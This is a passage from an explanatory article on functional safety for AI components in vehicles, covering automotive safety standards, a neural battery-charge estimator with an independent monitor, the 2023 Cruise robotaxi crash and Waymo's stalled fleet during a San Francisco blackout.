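The rating becomes part of a safety goal, such as "the battery must not overheat through overcharging (ASIL C)". The goal needs a safe state and a fault tolerant time interval. In NHTSA's sample figures, the car need not respond to overcharging while the battery is below a first temperature threshold. Between that threshold and a second, higher one, the car must reduce charging. Above the second, it must open the contactors, which disables the car. Either action must happen within an estimated 500 milliseconds.

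The half-second figure applies once the cells are already hot. A wrong charge estimate takes longer to do harm, and how long depends on the charger. Suppose a 60 kWh battery is full but is estimated to be at 90%. Unless something else stops it, the charger will add another 6 kWh. This takes about 51 minutes with a 7 kW home charger and 2.4 minutes with a 150 kW fast charger.

### Which standard covers which part

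*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a 2025 case study from the Swedish research institute RISE, describes the safety assessment of a neural network that estimates a battery's charge. Conventional estimators count the current flowing in and out, compare the battery's resting voltage with a known curve, or use a physical model of the cell. Martin Skoglund, who led the study, told Euronews (2025) that the traditional approach is slow and misses nuances of battery ageing that an AI component might capture.

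The RISE team used an existing recurrent network that takes 300 consecutive readings of voltage, current and temperature and returns a percentage. Even at 100 readings a second, collecting 300 would take three seconds, six times as long as NHTSA allows for opening the contactors. Voltage and temperature readings therefore have to trigger an emergency disconnection directly, without going through the network.

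The team regards gas escaping into the passenger compartment as the most severe hazard and links it to underestimates. The team doesn't assign an ASIL or write safety goals, so NHTSA's ASIL C is only a guide to how strict the requirements would be.

The study applies ISO 26262 to the item as a whole, the sensors, the contactors and the conventional software that prepares the network's inputs. It applies ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, to the trained model and the AI system around it. Safety requirements pass from the car to the network, and if the network can't meet them, the designers have to change the system around it, for instance by restricting the temperatures at which it operates or adding a second estimator.

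### Wrong with nothing broken

An estimator can be dangerously wrong even when every component works. Suppose a battery held 100 Ah (ampere-hours) when new and holds 80 Ah after years of use, but the estimator still uses 100 Ah in its calculations. The driver plugs in at 50%, and the charger adds 40 Ah. The battery is now full, since 40 Ah is half of 80. The estimator counts 40 Ah as 40% of 100, reports 90% and lets charging continue.

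A battery controller's fault checks include a range check for voltages that no cell could have, a timer for programs that have hung, and a memory check for corrupted data. None of them would react here, because the current sensor is accurate and the program is doing what its designers specified. A neural network trained only on new cells could make the same mistake, and its developers would have no single wrong number to correct.

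NHTSA's hazard analysis lists an underestimate as a malfunction regardless of its cause, so the hazard, its ASIL and the safe state can carry over when a neural network replaces the old estimator. The list of causes and any trigger that detects only broken parts can't carry over.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault. It attributes this harm to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance that become dangerous under certain conditions. An example is a camera that works as designed but can't detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 26262 covers the case where the camera breaks.

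ISO 21448 also screens risks differently. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analyse a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, misidentifies it as the motorway, and offers hands-free driving. The driver accepts, and the car drifts out of its lane and hits something. They score this S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so it is rated QM and requires no safe state. ISO 21448, however, requires a further assessment of the remaining risk for any scenario with severity and controllability scores above zero, even if it is rare.

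The paper attributes the QM rating to the driver's responsibility for the car. This assumption is generous, because the driver has just let go of the wheel when prompted by the car. With a controllability rating of C3, the same situation would be ASIL A.

According to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO 21448 applies only to functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings. An engine controller that uses AI to improve performance is outside that scope, and the RISE team treats its battery estimator as also outside it. ISO/PAS 8800 covers such systems and extends the idea of functional insufficiency to them.

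### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't repeat the hazard analysis, which it leaves to the vehicle-level standards. It starts with the safety requirements that this analysis places on the AI system and turns them into requirements that developers can test. For the battery, one might read: "The network must not underestimate charge by more than 5 percentage points in more than one charging session in 10,000, between −20°C and 45°C, in cells that have lost up to 30% of their capacity." (The numbers are invented.)

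The training and test sets must therefore include charging sessions with old cells in the cold. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a life cycle for datasets, which includes a safety analysis of gaps in the data. The network in the RISE study would fail the invented requirement. Its developers trained it on six discharge cycles and no charging, and the chosen version performs well at 25°C. This is acceptable for a demonstration, but an accurate research model can be far from one that a carmaker could defend. Showing with 95% confidence that a network meets the requirement would take about 30,000 independent charging sessions without a violation.

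ISO/PAS 8800 also gives developers a way to trace an insufficiency from its cause to its effect. Here, missing data on old cells leads to an underestimate, which leads to overcharging. The developers can collect more data, limit the network to newer batteries or add a protection outside it. They have to keep checking that their assumptions hold once cars are on the road, and a retrained model needs new approval as well as the usual impact analysis.

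The document doesn't specify how accurate a network must be for each ASIL. ISO considers the range of AI applications too wide for detailed requirements and asks each project to build its own safety argument. A project can easily get the numbers wrong. In an illustrative set of requirements for the hands-free function, Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 99% of decisions about whether the car is on a suitable road to be correct, with at most one wrong decision in ten hours. At five decisions a second, a network makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours, so it could meet the 99% requirement and still make 1,800 wrong decisions, 1,800 times the limit.

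### Stuck bits

The RISE team tested how the network reacts to corrupted inputs. Skoglund told Euronews that an AI component will probably encounter sensor faults during its lifetime. A faulty sensor's reading can be out of range, off by a constant amount, stuck at a value within the normal range, or oscillating. The team simulated stuck values in software.

The program stores each reading as 64 bits, and the researchers forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge. They left out the first two bits because faults there could have crashed the program. The remaining 62 bits, across three inputs and two kinds of fault, gave 372 combinations.

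The damage depended heavily on which bit was faulty. The program scales readings to between 0 and 1, but forcing the eleventh bit to 1 turns a reading of 0.3 into 1.2. Forcing the third bit to 0 turns the same reading into almost zero. Faults in the last bits had little effect.

Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. Stuck-at-0 faults distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the distorted temperature data affected the estimate least, so engineers can't judge the danger of an input error by its size alone. The effects also varied with the state of charge. One voltage fault had its largest effect below about 44% charge, and one current fault above about 73%, so a test at a single charge level could miss either.

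These results show that the network needs protection from bad inputs, but they provide little evidence about whether it is safe with good ones. The researchers compared each estimate with the network's own estimate from clean data rather than with the battery's true charge, so the comparison wouldn't reveal whether the network was already 10 points too low. They also reported the size of the errors but not their direction, although only underestimates lead to the hazard they were investigating. The data covered only discharging, while overcharging happens during charging. The researchers believe the results illustrate charging as well, but they didn't test that.

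### A simple monitor beside a complex estimator

The proposed protection is a monitor without AI that can block the network's output. It checks voltage and temperature and acts if they indicate that the battery is approaching a dangerous condition, regardless of the estimated charge. A cell's voltage rises towards a known limit as the cell charges, so the monitor can detect overcharging without knowing the charge percentage. In the example of the aged battery, it would respond to the full cells even though no component had failed.

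A carmaker may already have such a monitor, with a shutdown analysis that predates the network. The carmaker can largely reuse that analysis if the old voltage and temperature limits still apply. It has to revisit the analysis if it uses the network's extra accuracy to charge the battery closer to those limits, because that would raise the demand rate, as the process plant's optimiser did.

According to the study, the monitor must be able to intervene however the complex component fails. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network. Shared sensors are a weak point, as in the process plant, because a voltage reading stuck too low can cause errors in both the network and the monitor. The monitor therefore needs its own voltage measurement, or a temperature limit that acts early enough without one. The RISE team left testing the monitor to future work.

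Carmakers have long used a more elaborate version of this design for electronic throttles, in which a motor opens the engine's air valve in response to the accelerator pedal. An error could make the car accelerate by itself, so the controller has three levels of monitoring. The first level runs the engine and includes ordinary checks on its sensors. The second uses a simpler method to calculate how much torque the pedal position permits, and compares that with the torque the engine is producing. At the third level, a separate chip sends the main processor test questions with known answers. If the torque is too high or an answer is wrong, the system cuts power to the throttle motor, and springs return the valve to a nearly closed position.

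NHTSA describes a similar design for battery controllers with ASIL C or D hazards. The main controller calculates its results in two ways, and an auxiliary controller collects its own inputs and repeats the calculations with different algorithms. The auxiliary controller also sends the test questions at random, and it can shut down the main controller and put the car into a safe state.

The third level is much less useful with a neural network. A correct answer shows only that the processor is still running the network as its developers left it. A network that underestimates old batteries will do so consistently, so it will pass every time if the developers took the expected answers from the network itself.

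The second level works well for throttles because a simple calculation gives a good limit on torque. For battery charge, the simple alternative is the old estimator, which the carmaker wanted to improve on. Suppose the old estimator can be wrong by 8 percentage points in either direction and the network is normally within 2. They can disagree by 10 points when both are working normally, so the alarm threshold has to be at least 10 points. If the old estimator reads 8 points low, the network could read 18 points low without setting off the alarm. Voltage is a better check because it doesn't depend on either estimate.

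### FAME and the pedestrians it missed

Few AI functions have a check as simple as a voltage limit. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to monitor more complicated functions. Its Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME, unrelated to the driving glossary of the same name) translates safety requirements into precise rules about signals and their timing, then generates a small program that checks those rules while the AI runs. If the network breaks a rule, the program triggers a safe stop, a backup controller or a reduced mode of operation.

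They tested the monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The safety requirement was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead must keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the requirement 31 times without giving any warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, a pedestrian vanished from the detector's output for 12 frames while there was sun glare on the camera, and the monitor detected that a person it had been tracking nearby had disappeared.

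In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and suggest a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. But the monitor can't apply that rule on the road, where it has only the detector's output and no simulator data showing which objects are real pedestrians. The original rule has the same problem because it applies only to objects the detector has classified as pedestrians, so a person the detector never recognises may not trigger the monitor. To catch such errors, the monitor needs another source of information, such as radar.

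The sample is also small. Catching 29 of 31 failures is a rate of 93.5%, but the 95% confidence interval includes a miss rate of up to about one in five. Yang and Wang acknowledge that they tested only one detector and one type of rule, and only in simulation.

### Can an ASIL B monitor support an ASIL D function?

Yang and Wang argue that a monitor developed to ASIL B, together with a verified way of reaching the safe state, could support an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function. They base this on ASIL decomposition, which ISO 26262-9 allows when two redundant parts share a safety requirement. An ASIL D requirement can split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. If QM counts as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to 4.

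Yang and Wang don't give the network a rating. If the network is QM, an ASIL B monitor brings the total to 2, enough for an ASIL B function. An ASIL D function needs either an ASIL D monitor or an ASIL B network with the ASIL B monitor.

The mechanism that stops the car can't make up for the missing rating. It acts only after the monitor has detected a problem, so if the monitor misses a pedestrian, even perfectly reliable brakes won't help. The stopping mechanism is part of the same chain as the monitor and has to meet the same ASIL.

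Achieving ASIL B for the network would be difficult. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a way to argue that the network is safe, but has no fixed list of methods that would qualify it for ASIL B. Decomposition also requires each part to meet the original safety requirement by itself, and the pedestrian detector failed in 31 of the 100 difficult scenarios.

Leaving the network at QM and developing the monitor to the full ASIL is more realistic when the monitor is simple. For NHTSA's ASIL C battery hazard, engineers would need an ASIL C monitor that compares voltages and temperatures with fixed limits, which they know how to build.

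The designers also have to rule out common cause failures and show that a failure in one part can't spread to the other. FAME's monitor uses less than 0.1% of the processor time that the detector needs, so designers might want to run both on one computer, but then both would stop if that computer froze. A separate processor and power supply would solve this, but the monitor would still get its information from the detector's output. Decomposition doesn't relax the targets for random hardware failures, so the complete system still has to meet those for ASIL D.

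Even a monitor with the right ASIL may not catch enough errors. The ASIL determines how rigorously a team builds the monitor, and a flawless ASIL D version of FAME's monitor would have missed the same two pedestrians. If a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 29 out of 31, an error gets through about once in 15,500 hours. ISO 26262's target for random hardware failures at ASIL D is fewer than one in 100 million hours. That target doesn't apply to a network's mistakes, but to match it, the monitor could miss no more than one error in 100,000. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, a team would have to test the monitor on about 300,000 errors and see it catch every one.

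### False alarms at motorway speed

A monitor that reacts to weaker signs of trouble can catch more errors, but it will also stop the car more often when nothing is wrong. If the battery is charging in a garage, a false alarm leaves it less than fully charged in the morning. On a motorway, opening the contactors cuts power to the motor, and the car starts to coast in heavy traffic. The low-voltage supply may also fail, taking out the lights and the assistance for steering and braking. NHTSA assumes that fewer than 90% of drivers could control this situation and rates it ASIL C.

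That is the same rating as the overheating the monitor is meant to prevent. An ASIL C monitor must therefore disconnect the battery when the cells are in danger and must not disconnect it at speed when they aren't.

A short delay reduces false shutdowns. Suppose the monitor checks the battery ten times a second, and electrical noise produces a false reading once in 10,000 checks. If one bad reading is enough to open the contactors, each car loses power about 3.6 times an hour. If the monitor waits for three bad readings in a row and the errors are independent, a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven 400 hours a year, has about 1.4 such incidents a year. The wait uses 0.2 of the 0.5 seconds available. The delay doesn't prevent false shutdowns from a loose connector, which would produce bad readings one after another.

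The safe state can also depend on what the car is doing. For several electric shock hazards, NHTSA's sample design opens the contactors only below 5 km/h. For overheating at the intermediate temperatures, it reduces charging or power and lets the driver continue in a "limp home" mode, so a false alarm slows the car somewhat. Above the higher temperature, the car still has to disconnect the battery while moving, and the driver has to steer it to the side of the road.

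## A driverless taxi whose safety manoeuvre caused harm

When an electric car disconnects its battery at speed, the safety analysis relies on the driver to steer it to the side of the road. A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can do that, which changes how engineers rate its hazards and what they can count as a safe state.

When a vehicle has no driver, the controllability score reflects only what other road users might do to avoid harm, so most hazards get C3, the worst score. Going from C1 to C3 adds two points to the total that sets the ASIL. A hazard that scored 6 and needed only ordinary quality procedures becomes ASIL B, and one rated ASIL B becomes ASIL D.

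*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), a paper by BMW and three partners, uses lane keeping to show how much the driver contributes to safety. With a driver, the ASIL D hazard is violent steering, and a simple limit on steering force prevents it. Smaller errors get through, but the driver can correct them. The carmaker may therefore accept one failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours and confirm that figure in road tests. Without a driver, any of those smaller errors can end in a crash. A limit on force can't prevent them, because the same gentle steering is correct on a bend and wrong on a straight road. The cameras and the software that finds the lane therefore have to meet the safety requirement themselves.

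Removing the driver also changes the safe state. A driver-assistance function can reach its safe state by switching off at 120 km/h, because the driver is still steering. A driverless system has nobody to take over the steering, so it has to keep working until the car has stopped, and it has to choose where to stop. A stopped car is easier to keep safe than a walking robot because its parking brake holds it without power, but other traffic can still run into it.

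### Minimal risk and acceptable risk

Engineers call the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a stop a minimal risk manoeuvre, and its result a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of these terms. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines the condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems goes further by equating the minimal risk condition with a "safe condition". It defines the manoeuvre as one that aims to minimise risk by stopping the vehicle in that condition. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report, describes the manoeuvre as the system's capability to move the vehicle between normal operation and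 a minimal risk condition.

The texts also differ on who performs the stop. J3016 allows either a user or the driving system to do it, ISO/TR 4804 assigns it to the system, and ISO 21448 does not specify. This matters because a driving system that has just failed may be a poor choice to carry out the stop.

Several researchers argue that a minimal risk condition is not the same as a safe state. A minimal risk condition has the lowest risk of the options available at the time, while a safe state has a risk within a limit set in advance. Suppose a car with a failing sensor can't reach the hard shoulder, and its chance of a serious crash is 1 in 1,000 if it drives on and 1 in 5,000 if it stops in its lane. Stopping carries the least risk, but if the acceptable limit is 1 in 100,000, that risk is still twenty times the limit.

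Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds that safety is outside J3016's stated scope, so meeting its definition proves nothing about safety. Some of the researchers who compared the definitions had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line, with another vehicle behind it. They judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions. In their view, a manoeuvre that stops the car without analysing its surroundings shouldn't be called "minimal risk", even if it ends well.

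### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After one of them dragged a pedestrian, Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines from the two investigations.

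At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi, carrying no passengers, was crossing a junction beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was walking across the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. Times in the table run from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing; the robotaxi is moving at 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has sped up to 22 km/h |
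| −4.7 | She pauses in the next lane, in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is 6.55 m short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
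| 1.83 | It moves off again, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts as her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

No human driver could have been expected to avoid the robotaxi's impact. According to Exponent, an attentive driver takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to an expected hazard, and the woman was in the lane for only 0.78 seconds. A computer had a narrow chance of avoiding the impact, since Exponent calculates that a brake command at the instant she landed would have prevented contact. Stopping within 6.55 m from that speed takes a deceleration of about 5.2 m/s², which a car can exceed on a dry road.

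Exponent also concludes that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment for braking. The robotaxi had tracked both of them until then, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them.

The worst decision came after the first stop. Cruise's collision software used the type of object and the side of the car it had hit to estimate the severity of an impact, then selected a stopping manoeuvre. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle as a possible person, so it didn't matter here that the car no longer classified the woman as a pedestrian. But the software took her position from the tracking data just before the impact. By then the lidars, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her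 raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as an impact with the side of the car.

The software would have chosen an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but for a side collision it chose to pull over in the outermost lane. Although the robotaxi was already in that lane, its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software searched for a stopping place further on. After being still for about a twentieth of a second, the car dragged the woman at up to 12 km/h.

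The manoeuvre ended because the left rear wheel had turned a different distance from the others, which the software interpreted as a loss of driving ability. The cameras and lidars did not end it, although a side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout. Cruise ranked such losses in five levels. At level 3 the car pulled over, at level 4 it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and at level 5 it stopped quickly in its lane. Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop, but the car took three more seconds to come to rest, which Koopman considers more consistent with level 4. According to his reading of the Quinn Emanuel report, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet without this response.

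On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Cruise later said it had updated the software to address the underlying problems.

### Choosing a stop with the wrong picture

The trip on the hypothetical pressure vessel responds the same way whatever caused the pressure to rise. The robotaxi, however, had several ways of stopping, and choosing the right one required a correct account of the crash. That account came from the same perception system that had just lost track of the woman.

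The shutdown therefore violated the assumption of independence. The person under the front bumper was the hazard that required an emergency stop, and her position there also hid her from the lidars. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed, and the brakes, steering and motor all did what the software commanded. A calculation of random hardware failures would not have predicted this, because nothing had broken. Under ISO 21448, this was a functional insufficiency.

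The wheel-speed check worked because it was independent of the cameras, the lidars and the map, but it responded late. The signal it relied on appeared only once the car was dragging someone.

Koopman's main lesson is that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. If it can't, it should wait for a person to look. To apply this rule, Cruise's software would have needed only the type of object, which it got right, and not the side of the impact, which it got wrong.

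One could reasonably reply that pulling over is the safer choice after most collisions, because most leave nobody under the car, and a stationary car can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to move the car away from active traffic, after much public criticism of robotaxis stranded in the street. Koopman accepts that clearing the lane quickly is generally desirable.

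Whether pulling over is safer than waiting in the lane depends on what the car has hit. Suppose that waiting two minutes in a city lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury from a second crash, and that driving off with somebody trapped always causes a serious injury. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that somebody is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. That may well be true after a scrape with another car, but it is very unlikely after a collision with something the software already treats as a possible person. The threshold is higher on a fast road, where waiting is riskier, but a general preference for pulling over still isn't enough to decide what the car should do.

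Having the car wait for a person also has limits. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already moving. According to the investigation published by Cruise, interview notes record that one of them saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, yet the staff reported a "minor collision". A pause would have helped them stop the car only if they had understood what they were seeing.

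Koopman draws other lessons from the crash. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was right, but speeding up left less margin for anything unexpected, and California law requires drivers approaching somebody on a crossing to slow down. He also argues that a car should treat a collision in the next lane as a hazard to itself. After the crash, a bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had done so. He thinks the company removed the human safety supervisors from its cars too early.

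### Leaving the stopped condition

A process trip normally holds until somebody resets it. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examined what happens after a minimal risk manoeuvre and found no equally settled rule for road vehicles. They considered only private cars.

Kröger and Brettin listed nearly 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre and sorted them into three groups. The first covers problems within the car's operational design domain (the conditions its designers built it for), such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link, flash ice or objects on the road. The second covers cases where the car reaches the limits of that domain. The third covers misbehaving passengers and events the designers had not considered, or had considered only in a milder form.

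The cause matters because it determines what can happen next. A car that stopped for heavy rain may be able to continue when the rain ends, but one that lost its power supply may need a tow truck. Kröger and Brettin took five of the reasons and drew a "scenario tree" for each to trace the possibilities, in brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. A tree begins with the cause and branches at yes-or-no questions, such as whether the remote operator still has a connection, until it reaches an end state.

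In most of the cases examined, the car could start the manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or outside its design limits. Many branches ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic, sometimes with part of the system defective, which left the remote operator to make a difficult judgement. The branches have no probabilities, so the trees show which situations an operator could face but not how often they would occur.

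Leaving a car stopped in a motorway lane is dangerous. If the operator tries to move it to the hard shoulder, the connection may drop halfway, the faulty car may swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers may be surprised when it starts to move. Both choices can exceed the acceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping automated cars off any road where the manoeuvre could not end acceptably, even if they can drive on that road well. The same requirement applies to the process vessel, where engineers have to show that a safe state exists before they start the plant.

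The rules contain little on any of this. Under the EU regulation, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. The regulation leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's manual. Under German rules, the remote operator approves a manoeuvre that the car proposes, or suggests another if the car requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move the car if the system can't. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed procedure for removing a car whose fault persists.

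ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes operation. This requirement resembles the reset on a process trip, but it might not have stopped the Cruise car from moving again, because it applies once a vehicle has reached its minimal risk condition and Cruise's software did not classify the first stop as one. To cover that crash, a rule would have to apply to any stop after a collision.

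### A failure budget for each scenario

Rules on stopping don't specify how often the system may get it wrong. Werling and colleagues argue that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives a workable way to turn an acceptable accident rate for the whole car into a requirement for each part. Their framework attempts to provide one.

They developed it for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. Personal Pilot is a level 3 system on SAE's scale from 0 to 5, so the driver has to take over when asked, whereas a level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within its operating conditions. But a level 3 driver who is looking away can't correct a sudden error, so the engineers face much the same problem as a robotaxi's designers.

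The framework begins with a target for the whole system, which must injure fewer people per hour than human drivers do, with a margin. In the paper's illustrative figures, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours. The engineers then list scenarios that could lead to harm and give each a share of the permitted total. For a short-lived scenario, the injury rate is

λ_injury = λ_s × p_b × p_c × p_i

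Here λ_s is the hourly rate at which the scenario occurs, p_b the probability that the system responds dangerously, p_c the probability that this response leads to a collision, and p_i the probability that the collision causes the injury in question.

Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls just in front of the car six times in a billion hours. Even if the system never reacts and every case ends in a collision, with one collision in ten causing a severe injury, the rate of severe injuries is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. They accept that rate and require no protection, which is the simplest outcome of their analysis. If a feature such as automatic lane changing would need an unrealistically low failure rate, they remove the feature.

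Their main example falls between these. The car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, which suddenly comes into view. This happens once in 50 hours, a failure to react always causes a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. With a budget of one death in a billion hours, the permitted probability of failure is

p_b = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one failure in 2 million encounters. ISO 26262's tables rate the same scenario S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B. On IEC 61508's scale, the permitted failure rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour lies on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The second-lowest automotive level can therefore go with an extremely demanding performance target.

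Testing the complete system against that target with 95% confidence would take about 6 million encounters without a failure. Werling and colleagues instead use a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own software, and have the car brake hard when at least two detect the danger. If each sensor misses with probability p and the misses are independent, the system fails with a probability of about 3p². The system then meets the target if each sensor misses no more than one encounter in about 2,450, which a team can demonstrate with roughly 7,300 encounters without a miss.

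The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If 1% of each sensor's misses had a common cause that also blinded a second sensor, such as heavy spray, this alone would produce about 4 failures in a million encounters, eight times the allowance. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first estimate. They train the three channels on separate data, and their framework analyses dependence in a further step. The framework then combines measured sensor errors in simulations of each scenario to estimate the remaining risk and identify which uncertainty contributes most.

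The ISO rules do not allow a lower ASIL for this arrangement. Decomposition would require each sensor channel to meet the original requirement on its own, and none can, so all three stay at ASIL B.

A framework of this kind could have covered the Cruise crash only if somebody had listed "drives off with a person underneath" as a scenario. Werling and colleagues concede that no method they know of can find every scenario. According to Koopman, Cruise staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical". The framework also excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent. The robotaxi's first impact might fall under that exclusion, so an analyst would have to take care not to exclude the dragging as well.

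### What the current rules require

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, replaced ISO/TR 4804. It gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. It is a technical specification, so manufacturers must follow it only where a contract or regulation requires it.

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026, as Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life, show that their test methods are credible, and monitor and report on the cars' performance in service. Each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

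The forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, countries in the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for this. WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but an official of the forum's working party told AFP they would take effect in January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement better, because that agreement gives member countries six months to object.

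Comparing the Cruise car with a competent human driver would have separated its collision with the woman from its driving on afterwards. Exponent found that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too, but that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

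## A robotaxi fleet that stopped together

The Cruise crash depended on how one car stopped. In December 2025, another company's robotaxis stopped all over the same city, blocking buses, an ambulance and fire crews. Any one of those stops alone would have caused little trouble on an ordinary day.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive, the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers. Many traffic lights went dark.

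Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. The worker advises the car but does not drive it. Waymo explains in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks as a precaution when it was starting out.

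Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed most of the service the next day.

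Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help, though some had ordinary causes such as a congested merge. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The 96% figure doesn't measure how long the stops lasted, since a car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving off counts the same as one that paused for two minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

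*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. One Waymo held up firefighters at the substation fire itself, and another blocked a crew on its way to a second fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency believes its staff recorded only some of the incidents, but it concedes that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

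Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Cars remained on the streets after the rides ended because they still had to get to a parking place or a depot.

Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* later reported this as fact. In its filing, Waymo attributed the stoppage to the volume of requests and did not mention a lost connection. A backlog of requests is the better-supported explanation, but either failure would have affected every car that needed help.

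### A queue of 800 cars

An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Eight hundred cars each send one help request an hour, and each request takes two minutes to answer. One person can answer 30 requests an hour, so 40 staff can answer 1,200. They receive 800, so cars seldom wait long.

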